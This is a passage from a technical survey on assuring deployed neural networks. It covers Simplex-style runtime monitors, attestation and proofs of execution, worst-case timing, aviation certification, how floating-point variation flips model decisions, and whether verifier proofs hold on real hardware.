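Engineers call this pattern runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An unverified advanced controller runs the system while a monitor checks a condition on the system's state. If the condition fails, the monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller.

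Sha illustrates the idea with a student who can prove that a slow sorting program, bubble sort, is correct but can't prove the same of a faster one, heapsort. The student runs heapsort first and passes its result to bubble sort. If heapsort worked, bubble sort makes one quick pass and changes nothing. If heapsort left the list out of order, bubble sort slowly sorts it. The final list is in order either way, as long as heapsort stops and has only rearranged the items.

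A vehicle is harder to protect than a list because nobody can undo a bad command, so the monitor has to act while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the braking rate, so the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres to stop.

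A monitor that waited until the obstacle was 40 metres away would act too late. Suppose it checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.4 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the network accelerates the car at its maximum rate, say 2 metres per second squared, for the whole 0.5 seconds. The car then covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It needs another 21²/10 = 44.1 metres to stop, for a total of 54.35 metres.

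The monitor therefore lets the network continue only if the obstacle is more than 54.35 metres away, and it recalculates this threshold from the current speed at every check. If a check passes, the car can still stop in time whatever the network does before the next one. Each step either starts the brakes or preserves this condition, as Hoare's division program preserves its equation. The argument covers every output the network could produce, so it doesn't depend on the weights or how the processor rounds.

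The other numbers do have to be right. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the same monitor would let it hit the obstacle at about 48 kilometres per hour. A monitor that assumed the wet-road figure would require 83.75 metres, and on dry roads it would often take over unnecessarily.

The pattern also needs a condition that the monitor can check without relying on the model. Radar can measure the distance to a solid object without recognising what the object is. If the distance came from the same camera network that drives the car, the monitor would share the network's mistakes. For many tasks, such as a chatbot giving medical advice, no independent measurement exists.

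Finally, the system needs a safe fallback and enough time to reach it. A car can usually stop, though stopping on a motorway has its own risks, but an aircraft needs a fallback that keeps it flying. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older 747.

The best in-service record of this pattern comes from software that monitors human pilots, which the US Air Force has installed in F-16 fighters since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does not react, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. Its designers prioritised not interfering with the pilot over preventing crashes, because pilots would switch off a system that kept taking over. The record shows the pattern can work where the condition is simple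 and the fallback is a single manoeuvre. It doesn't include a failure rate, and it is weaker evidence for city streets, where nobody has a map of the obstacles.

A monitor also makes low failure rates easier to demonstrate. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs once in ten million hours. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 30 million hours of testing without a failure, whereas 30,000 staged emergencies are enough to test the monitor. But here again, the failures may not be independent. Heavy rain can confuse the camera network and lengthen the stopping distance at the same time, so the monitor may be least reliable when it is most needed.

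### Showing that the intended model ran

A monitor limits the effects of a bad output, but it doesn't show whether the output came from the approved model. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a survey of the problems of running models on small devices, gives the example of face recognition used to authorise a payment. If the device's owner can alter the model or its result, whoever releases the money has no reason to trust the result.

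The usual remedy is remote attestation. A small protected part of the chip, the root of trust, computes a digital fingerprint of the installed software and signs it with a key that other software cannot read. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. This establishes which software is on the device, but does not guarantee how the device will behave afterwards.

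A proof of execution adds that information. The verifier sends a request containing a fresh number, and the device runs a specified function from beginning to end. The root of trust then signs a statement that ties the number to the code, the settings and the output. Because the number is new each time, the device can't reuse an old result.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) produces such proofs on a microcontroller, where memory is the main difficulty. Many Arm microcontrollers have TrustZone-M, which separates a secure part of the chip from the part that runs ordinary software. On the paper's test board, the secure part has 64 kilobytes of memory, but even its small image classifier takes up 76 kilobytes. Moving the inference software there would also add tens of thousands of lines of code to the one part of the chip that must be free of bugs.

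They therefore leave the model and its code in ordinary memory and use the secure part as a guard. When the device loads the model, the guard checks the fingerprint and locks the memory so that other software can't change it. When a signed request arrives, the guard turns off interrupts, the signals that let other software take over the processor, and unlocks the memory. The inference code reads the camera, runs the model and returns a label. The guard then erases the working memory, locks the rest again and signs the result. No other software can run between the unlocking and the signing. The guard has 1,523 lines of code, compared with 34,865 if everything ran in the secure part.

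One run took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07 per cent) longer than without the guard. This figure excludes the 230 milliseconds needed to sign the proof, which Kiri and colleagues leave out because any device that signs its results would need that time. But compared with a device that signs nothing, the proof makes each run about 20 per cent longer, which is still a small delay for a sensor that reports once a minute.

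The proof covers the code that reads the camera as well as the network, so it includes the part of the device where most of the variation between phones arises. The verifier doesn't need to see the picture, which protects the owner's privacy. The guarantee assumes that the guard's code has no flaws and that nobody physically attacks the chip, for instance by disturbing its power supply. Kiri and colleagues also tried to read and overwrite the protected memory, replay an old request, exceed the permitted number of runs and substitute another model's identifier. The device blocked every attempt, but this was only a basic check because they tried each attack once.

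Arm designed its Confidential Computing Architecture for the more powerful processors in phones and home routers. It lets a device create protected virtual machines, called realms, which even the software that manages them can't read. In *GUARANTEE*, Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024) put a whole image classifier in a realm. The provider sends the model only after the realm has attested that it started correctly. No chip with the architecture was available, so they used Arm's simulator, where the classifier needed 1.7 times as many instructions as in an ordinary virtual machine. A simulator's instruction count is only a rough guide to how long a real chip would take.

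With all these methods, the verifier checks a signature instead of repeating the computation, so it needs neither a tolerance for rounding differences nor a copy of the operator's hardware.

But attestation can't show that the answer is right. As *TinyMLOps* points out, the genuine model may make a mistake, or the user may give it a forged input, such as a photograph held in front of the camera. Attestation also may not show which kernels ran. When ONNX Runtime silently used a different execution provider on the Raspberry Pi, the software was genuine, so a fingerprint of the installed files would have matched.

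### Proofs that need no trusted chip

Attestation requires the verifier to trust the chip and its maker. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. The device or a server produces a short proof that running a certain model gives a certain output, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights.

An old test for matrix multiplication shows how checking a result can take less work than computing it. Suppose someone claims that C = A × B, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a column r of random numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only three million. If the verifier works with remainders after division by a large prime p, a wrong C passes for at most one in p choices of r. Modern proof systems use related random checks, together with methods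 that hide the numbers.

The test requires exact equality, so an honest result with rounding errors would fail it. Proof systems can reproduce floating-point rounding exactly, but each addition then requires many extra steps to align and round the digits. Developers therefore usually convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic, in which whole numbers stand for fractions. With a scale of 1,024, for example, 0.137 becomes 140 and 1.7 becomes 1,741. Dividing their product, 243,740, by 1,024 returns it to the original scale. The proof shows that 243,740 = 238 × 1,024 + 28 and that the remainder, 28, lies between 0 and 1,023. Without the limit on the remainder, someone could cheat by choosing a different quotient and adjusting the remainder to match. The result, 238, stands for 0.2324, while the exact product is 0.2329.

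As with INT8 quantisation, the developer has to test the converted model again, and the proof applies only to that model.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. *TinyMLOps* reported in 2022 that verifiable computation added only about 5 per cent to the running time of small networks for handwritten digits and speech, but still required a very large amount of computation for large models. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes on a GPU to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model, when the run itself normally takes about a second. Provers have since become faster, but Kiri and colleagues consider cryptographic methods unsuitable for low-power devices, so they rely on the chip instead.

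### Finishing on time

A correct output can still cause an accident if it arrives late. In the braking example, a monitor that checked every 0.3 seconds rather than every 0.1 would have to intervene at 60.3 metres instead of 54.35. Engineers therefore want to know a program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on a given processor for any input. Measurements give only the longest time observed. An analysis tool can calculate a guaranteed limit by following every possible path through the machine code and adding up the longest time each step can take.

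Most neural networks suit this analysis because they carry out the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. The difficulty comes from the software that runs them. Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* that TensorFlow Lite, then a popular choice for small devices, makes many decisions while running and depends on an operating system, so an analysis tool can't list every path the program could take. To measure the effect, they ran a network with only nine connections a million times on a Raspberry Pi. The average run took 0.027 milliseconds and the longest took 15.1, more than 500 times as long.

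They then wrote a tool that turns a trained network into plain C code with fixed loops. For a network that steers a model racing car, this code was about ten times slower than TensorFlow Lite on average, but its longest run was shorter, at 1.4 milliseconds instead of 2.3. On a processor designed for predictable timing, the analysis gave a running-time limit of 82.83 milliseconds with fixed-point numbers, within the car's deadline of 100. With floating-point numbers the limit was 3,235 milliseconds, partly because the timing of floating-point operations is hard to predict. Fixed-point arithmetic makes timing easier to guarantee and also makes sums independent of their order.

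ACETONE is a similar tool for aircraft, from ONERA and its partners. It generates C code that reproduces the trained network's outputs to within a small numerical error, and engineers can calculate the code's worst-case execution time. The original version generated code for only one processor core. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues extended it to several in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026), because aircraft makers are moving to multi-core processors but aren't yet ready to install dedicated AI chips.

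The new version assigns each layer to a core and sets the order of execution before the program runs. When one core needs another's result, it waits for a flag in shared memory. Sometimes the tool has several cores compute the same layer, because that takes less time than passing the result between them. In the test network, each of the four cores computes all of the first five layers.

The table shows how much time the four-core version of that network saved, in the calculated worst case and in measurements on a real processor.

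| Part of the network | Calculated saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 8% | 8% |
| Part with parallel branches | 46% | 31% |

The overall saving is small because the tool doesn't split two early layers that account for 83 per cent of the calculated time. Even if everything else took no time, the saving could not exceed 17 per cent. A developer can divide such layers by hand beforehand. In the parallel part, the measured saving was lower because cores sometimes had to wait before overwriting shared data.

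These results don't yet amount to a timing guarantee for the real processor. The analysis tool didn't support that processor, so Aït-Aïssa and colleagues calculated the worst case for a different one. They also assumed a safety margin for the delays that cores cause each other when they use the same memory, instead of studying those delays in detail. In their measurements, this interference slowed the input layer considerably. Another layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine runs and much longer in the tenth. Nobody can tell from ten runs whether the margin is large enough.

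A system with a monitor depends less on the network's timing, since the monitor can treat a late output as a failure and start the fallback. The monitor and the fallback still need guaranteed time limits, and the network must not delay them. Proof of execution can conflict with this requirement. Kiri and colleagues' design turns off interrupts for more than a second, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 23 metres. The monitor would therefore have to run on a separate processor.

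### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation has the most developed rules for deciding how much assurance each part of a system needs. Its standards assign software and hardware a level based on how much harm a failure could cause. Level A is for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, and the target of one failure in a billion hours applies to such failures. Level B is for hazardous failures, level C for major ones and level D for minor ones.

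Some of the established evidence means little for a neural network. At the higher levels, for example, testers have to show that their tests exercise all the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing alternatives in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, though applicants can already use it to prepare for certification. Proposed Issue 3, released on 3 June 2026 and open for comment until 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, including operations with no person present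 (EASA, 2026).

Formal rules are at an earlier stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

Manufacturers are also waiting for an industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it jointly so that regulators on both sides of the Atlantic can accept the same evidence. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, although EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, gave a target of 31 December 2026. In March 2026, Aït-Aïssa and colleagues described the standard as still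 unpublished.

Both the European guidance and the draft standard exclude the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will at first accept only applications whose learned components contain no level A or B items. EASA also requires developers to train the model on labelled examples and finish training before it enters service. The first edition of the draft standard, ED-324, covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

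EASA's requirements also address differences between the training computer and the one on the aircraft. Developers must document every change they make to a model for deployment and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. If they later change the processor or its software, they must work out which evidence to produce again. The draft of ED-324 requires a similar check that the installed model performs as well as the trained one. An error budget like the one for the helicopter weight estimator can provide this evidence.

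The European aviation regulator, EASA, expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain how a model works, and it is exploring runtime monitors as a form of evidence. But placing a learned component inside a larger system, or putting a monitor around it, doesn't by itself qualify the component for a lower level of scrutiny.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual projects. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, on the evidence needed for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The pilot in effect serves as both monitor and fallback. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person also needs training, alerts and a workable way to override the system.

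## How often numerical variation changes a decision

People who want identical bits and people who accept tolerances disagree mainly about how often a rounding difference changes anything that matters, and each side can cite an experiment. On the Raspberry Pi, switching kernels changed all 1,000 floating-point outputs but no labels, while 1,000 identical requests to a language model produced 80 different answers. Whether a rounding difference changes the result depends on how far the scores move and how close the top two were beforehand.

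### The margin rule

Suppose a classifier picks the class with the highest score, and each score differs between two devices by at most ε. The leading score can fall by at most ε and a rival score can rise by at most ε, so the lead, or margin, can shrink by at most 2ε. If the margin is larger than 2ε, both devices choose the same class. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) proves this rule and a similar one for probabilities.

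If a model scores "cat" at 2.31, "fox" at 2.29 and "dog" at 2.10, the margin between the top two is 0.02. If each score can vary by at most ε = 0.005, "cat" stays at or above 2.305 and "fox" at or below 2.295, so the label can't change. If ε is 0.015, "cat" could fall to 2.295 while "fox" rises to 2.305, so the label could change. "Dog" is 0.21 behind "cat" and could equal it only if ε were at least 0.105.

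A small margin makes a change possible but not certain. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that a rival token overtakes the leader exactly when it gains more on the leader than the original margin. If rounding raises the scores of "cat" and "fox" by the same amount, their order does not change.

The rule also reveals an error in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which uses the same three scores to illustrate how a deviation of only 0.0002 can change the winner. A deviation that small can't close a gap of 0.02, and the second score in the paper's example rises by 0.0203.

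The number of decisions that change also depends on how common near-ties are. For small deviations, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) approximates the share of changed decisions as half the density of margins near zero, multiplied by the average amount the margin moves. The formula includes the half because about half of the movements widen the margin. Under this approximation, doubling the deviation should double the number of changed decisions.

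Measurements in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* fit this fairly well. They cover 32,640 next-token choices by a small language model, first processed alone and then in a batch of 32. No choices changed in 32-bit floating point (FP32), and 45 changed in 16-bit half precision (FP16). BF16 has rounding steps eight times as coarse as FP16, which suggests about 360 changes, and the test found 320. In another FP16 test, all 62 changes occurred where the margin was below 0.05, a range that contained 4.3 per cent of the choices.

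### Models that make one decision per input

For classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, the evidence supports allowing a numerical tolerance rather than requiring identical bits. Kasa and colleagues changed the batch shape for a large set of text classifiers and found no changed label in 226,104 FP32 comparisons. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with the tools that developers use to prepare models for phones and servers. All 34 strict FP32 conversions reproduced every label, on 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

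Four of Rane's INT8 image classifiers changed between 2.4 and 4.1 per cent of the original models' labels, although their accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the originals'. One INT8 version of ResNet-50 corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. In a typical case from another converter, the original model gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the converted model reversed their order.

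A converter needs sample inputs to choose its step sizes. When Rane repeated the ResNet-50 conversion with different sample pictures, the two INT8 versions disagreed on 3.4 per cent of the images. INT8 can therefore give identical outputs across devices only if the developer converts the model once and ships that same file to every device. Rane ran these tests on PC processors and GPUs, not on phones.

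Kasa and colleagues found another exception in INT8, where some software recalculates the step size for each batch, so other people's texts can affect a result. In one type of classifier, changing the other texts in a batch of 256 changed about 3.7 per cent of the labels. Using a fixed step size removed the effect.

The margin rule assumes that both runs receive the same input, which isn't always true. Software often pads shorter texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. In Kasa and colleagues' GPT-2 classifiers, the padding came before the text and shifted the position number of every real word, so the model in effect received a different input. About one in five labels changed, including some with wide margins. Numbering only the real words fixed the problem, which no numerical tolerance would have done.

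### Why generated text is more fragile

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, and the highest-scoring tokens are often nearly tied. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size in BF16 altered 2.1 per cent of a language model's next-token choices and 0.14 per cent of the verdicts of a two-way classifier that reads the model's internal values.

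Each chosen token becomes part of the input for all later ones. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the values that a model stores for each token in a batched run with those in a deterministic run. In Llama-3.1-8B, the deviation stayed flat until the first changed token and then jumped about fortyfold. After that token, the two runs process different texts, so the original ε no longer limits the difference between their scores.

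Even a small chance of change at each token makes a change likely somewhere in a long answer. If each token has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of changing, a 1,000-token answer stays identical with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Chu and colleagues measured higher rates, of 0.3 to 1.3 per cent per token, for five models in BF16, counting only positions before the texts had diverged. Under the same independence assumption, about 5 per cent of 1,000-token answers would stay identical at the lowest of these rates, and about two in a million at the highest.

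But the risk varies from token to token and is not independent, because it is concentrated at near-ties, which are much more common in some texts than in others. Suppose half of all texts have a risk of 0.002 per token and the other half have none. The average is still 0.001, but 57 per cent of texts stay identical instead of 37 per cent.

The deviations follow a pattern rather than varying independently from run to run. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 produced identical statistics, and batching had no effect at one text length. Many runs can therefore diverge at the same word, as the answers about Feynman did.

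A constant rate of divergence per token can still be a reasonable approximation when averaged over many prompts. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compares ordinary generation with a faster method that checks four tokens at a time. The texts had diverged for 32 per cent of 150 prompts by token 64 and for 60 per cent by token 128. A constant rate would predict 54 per cent for the second figure, which is within the statistical uncertainty.

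### Wording, answers and average accuracy

*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure changes in answers separately from changes in wording. The team ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On a task about humorous names, GPT-4o's wording varied between runs for every question, but it chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2 per cent of them. On college mathematics it did so for only half. Accuracy on some tasks varied by up to 15 per cent between runs, and longer outputs were less stable.

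These models are old, and Atil and colleagues ran them on hosted services whose hardware and software they could not inspect. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was deterministic. This suggests that the serving software caused the variation, but the test could not separate batching from other causes.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. They ran each model in twelve controlled set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. On 500 mathematics problems in BF16, its text differed between set-ups for more than 90 per cent of the problems, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 percentage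 point. In FP32, the text differed for 2.2 per cent of the problems and the standard deviation was 0.12 percentage points.

On AIME 2024, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. Each of the competition's 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers are enough to move the average. FP16 did not reliably reduce the variation, since the other reasoning model's accuracy varied more in FP16 than in BF16 on this test.

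Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one layer at a time, just before the arithmetic. Less than 3.4 per cent of the texts then diverged, and the model needed 34 per cent less memory than in full FP32. LayerCast makes the numerical deviation so small that it reverses few near-ties, but it can't guarantee identical text. Full FP32 takes about twice as long as BF16, and LayerCast does its arithmetic in FP32 too.

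Newer experiments measure changes in text, final answer and correctness on the same questions. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) tested Qwen3 4B on 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Restarting the server with nothing else changed altered 24.6 per cent of the texts and 3.0 per cent of the final answers. Only 1.4 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong or the reverse, since a wrong answer can also change into another wrong one. The table also includes three other changes that Rane tested and a comparison of BF16 with FP16 by Du and colleagues on 100 mathematics problems.

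| Model and change | Different text | Changed between right and wrong | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, requests in another order | 29.0% | 1.7% | 0.2 points |
| Qwen3 4B, cache in 8-bit floating point | 54.2% | 3.4% | 0.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B, weights in 8-bit floating point | 55.4% | 3.4% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, FP16 instead of BF16 | 82% | 19% | 1 point |

In the last row, nine problems were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so overall accuracy barely changed even though 19 per cent of the answers switched between right and wrong. That model solved barely more than a quarter of the problems. A Llama model that solved about two-thirds of them switched on only 2 per cent, so the 19 per cent is a poor guide to stronger models.

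Batch-invariant kernels eliminated all of Rane's restart and reordering differences and slowed the server's text generation by only about 4 per cent. That slowdown is much smaller than in earlier tests, but Rane calls the figure indicative because the GPU was shared. The 8-bit formats still changed 3.4 to 3.9 per cent of the grades, because changing the number format changes the computation.

### Medical models on several GPUs

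*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compares medical models on a single device with the same models split across two or four GPUs. It reports disagreement rates of 21 to 43 per cent for image-only models and 32 to 98 per cent for models that take images and text.

These percentages are the share of images for which a search program found a slightly altered version that produced a correct answer on the single device and a wrong one on the GPUs. The program could change each pixel by up to about 8 of 255 brightness steps. The results show that such inputs often exist close to a real image, which matters if somebody might tamper with the image, but they don't show how often a hospital would encounter one in ordinary scans.

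Wang and colleagues tested one language model, HuatuoGPT2-7B, on unmodified inputs. Its output differed between one device and two GPUs for about 25 per cent of the questions in two collections and 46 per cent in a third. The study didn't separate changes in wording from changes in medical advice, so these figures can't be compared with Rane's 3.0 per cent of changed answers.

They also found that a few layers amplified most of the numerical differences. Using higher precision for only those layers reduced the search's average success rate from 56 to 21 per cent. For one model on vLLM, however, the rate was still 86 per cent.

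### Which uses each change harms

Changed wording rarely matters to a reader. In Du and colleagues' programming test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both formats for only 26.2 per cent of the problems, but both versions got the same pass or fail result for 97.6 per cent. Differences in wording do matter to an auditor who compares texts to detect tampering, and to software that expects an answer in a fixed form.

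When an answer changes for the worse, it harms the person who receives it, such as a patient or benefits claimant, even if someone else's answer improves and the average stays the same. Changed answers can also make regression tests unreliable. In Rane's experiment, pairs of identical restarts received different grades on 25 to 62 questions. An automatic check that used the pair with the fewest differences as its baseline rejected an unchanged configuration. Rane recommends using at least three baseline runs or batch-invariant kernels.

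Scores can change even when the label stays the same. Kasa and colleagues found that changing the batch shape in BF16 changed one prediction's probability by 56.7 percentage points. Much smaller changes can affect a device that acts only above a threshold such as 0.8, or a search engine that ranks results by score.

Changes in average accuracy are mainly a problem for people who compare models. If two models differ by 3 points on a 30-problem test, the difference could come from the choice of GPU.

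### Measuring margins on field inputs

A developer could find out how often numerical variation changes a decision in a given application by measuring the margins on inputs from the field and comparing them with the deviation between devices. To do this, the developer saves a sample of real inputs, runs it on every supported device and records the scores. The inputs don't need labels.

Suppose no score in a sample of 10,000 pictures differs between devices by more than 0.004. Every picture whose top two scores are more than 0.008 apart then keeps its label. If only 12 pictures have smaller margins, at most 0.12 per cent of the sample can change label, and making the results bit-identical would bring very little benefit. If 800 do, the developer has a reason to make them bit-identical. Scores for pictures outside the sample could differ by more than 0.004, but if the pictures are independent,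 the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that this would happen for at most 0.03 per cent of similar pictures.

A developer who measures how much the gap between the two scores changes should compare that change with the margin without doubling it, because it already includes the movement of both scores. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* doubles it, which is safe but stricter than necessary. For generated text, the developer needs the margin at every token and should count the answers that contain at least one near-tie.

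Near-ties are rare in a random sample, so a quick check can select for them. In the converter study, Rane picked the 200 pictures with the smallest margins from 2,000 spare training pictures. One INT8 conversion changed the labels of 51 of these pictures and 10 of 200 random ones. The selected set detected all 40 image-model versions that changed at least 0.5 per cent of the labels in the full test. It shows whether two versions give different labels, but only a field sample can show how often users would notice.

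Software can also check the margin while it runs. Chu and colleagues used deterministic kernels to recompute only the tokens with small margins. For Llama-3.1-8B, recomputing 18.6 per cent of the tokens made every tested text repeatable. A medical device could instead refer cases with small margins to a doctor.

*Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (Pazienza, 2026) examines how changing the processor affects the rankings of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures for each random seed and ranks them by score. The median margin between the top two scores was 0.0012. Changing the processor typically moved a score by a quarter to a half of that margin, and it changed the top-ranked candidate in 18 to 21 per cent of 300 predictions.

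Yet the prediction switched between correct and incorrect in only about 3.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 10 per cent when the seed was changed. When the top candidate changed, the binding molecule's predicted position typically shifted by less than 0.2 ångström, a small fraction of the width of an atom. Developers therefore also need to check what the near-tied outputs are, because a tie between "pedestrian" and "shadow" is much more dangerous than one between two almost identical structures.

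## Whether a proof about the ideal network holds for the deployed one

Verifiers that win competitions prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. A phone or server instead rounds after each operation, and the order of operations depends on its kernels. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and several other leading verifiers as assuming exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. A property can therefore be correctly proved for the ideal network and still fail on the device.

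### Misclassified pictures inside verified regions

Jia and Rinard showed that this happens with real software in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They trained small classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. They used a complete verifier, MIPVerify, to prove that a picture's label stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 0.1 (MNIST) or 2/255 (CIFAR-10), on a scale from 0 to 1. Then they searched within those limits for pictures that the running network labels differently.

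Around most pictures, the correct label's score leads by far more than rounding could remove, so Jia and Rinard darkened each picture until the verifier could only just prove the property. The lead is then almost zero somewhere in the region around the darkened picture. They used the verifier to help find such a point, then made tiny random changes to it until the network, when run, gave another label.

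They tried 32 pictures from each dataset on five implementations of convolution in the PyTorch library, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which rearranges a convolution to save time but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes. Some of the other attempts failed only because the verifier ran out of time, so 82 is a minimum.

These pictures were chosen to be at the limit of what the verifier could prove. Murray tested ordinary pictures, using a certifier (a program that issues robustness proofs) that calculates in exact fractions and had been formally verified by other researchers. For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray searched around every certified test picture for an 8-bit picture that the network labels differently in 32-bit arithmetic, and found none. Counterexamples existed for specially constructed pictures, but only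 in regions with a radius of about two millionths or less, which is far too small to matter in practice.

The result changed when Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of those, the search now found a misclassified picture inside the certified region. For the altered CIFAR-10 classifier, it did so for 370, or 7.9 per cent of the certified pictures. Rounding is thus unlikely to falsify a robustness proof for a network trained in the ordinary way, but anyone who accepts a network from a stranger because of such a proof is taking a risk. Voráček and Hein reached a similar conclusion about certificates based on random noise.

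### The deployed verification problem

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, define what a verifier would have to prove about a device. Let f(x) be the exact network's output, arranged so that the property holds when f(x) ≥ 0. For robustness, f(x) is the correct label's lead over each other label. The usual problem is to show that

f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region D.

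Now let E be the deployment environment, including the number format, the rounding rule and the order of operations. Szász and colleagues write r(x; E) for the set of all outputs that the device might produce for x. The set has one member if the environment is deterministic and may have many if the order of addition varies. The deployed problem is to show that

z ≥ 0 for every z in r(x; E) and every x in D that the device can represent.

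A verifier is called theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the ideal network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs on the device.

Careful verifiers already round the limits of their intervals outwards, so the final interval is certain to contain the exact result. It may still not contain the device's result, even when the computation is only a sum of three numbers.

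In 32-bit floating point, the next number after 16,777,216 (2²⁴) is 16,777,218. Suppose a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 from left to right. It gets 2 and then 16,777,218, both without rounding, so its interval contains only 16,777,218. A device that starts with the large number first computes 16,777,216 + 1. The result lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it down to 16,777,216. The second 1 is lost to rounding in the same way, so the device returns 16,777,216, which is outside the verifier's interval.

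The verifier made no mistake in this example, because 16,777,218 is the exact sum. Calculating with more digits would give the same interval and the same false conclusion about the device.

Szász and colleagues also prove that the verifier's interval does contain the device's output if the verifier adds in the same order as the device and uses the same number format. At each step the device rounds either up or down, and the interval allows for both. If the order is unknown or varies, the verifier needs the orders that give the lowest and highest possible results, and no simple rule finds them. Adding the largest number first gave the lower result above, but with 16,777,216 and three copies of 1.25 it gives the higher one, 16,777,222, while adding the smallest first gives 16,777,220. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard.

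Existing verifiers were tested on networks built to behave differently depending on the environment. Every verifier tested, including a forerunner of α,β-CROWN, certified some of these networks without detecting the change in behaviour.

### Verifying the program instead of the formula

Engineers could avoid the gap by verifying the code that the device runs. General-purpose software verifiers can do this in principle, because they analyse what a C program does with actual 32-bit numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested how well these verifiers handle neural networks. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 pieces of C code, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each comes with a property to check, and for most of them the correct answer is known by construction, from a confirmed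 counterexample, or from a test of every 32-bit input.

One of the functions is SoftSign, which some networks use in place of a ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

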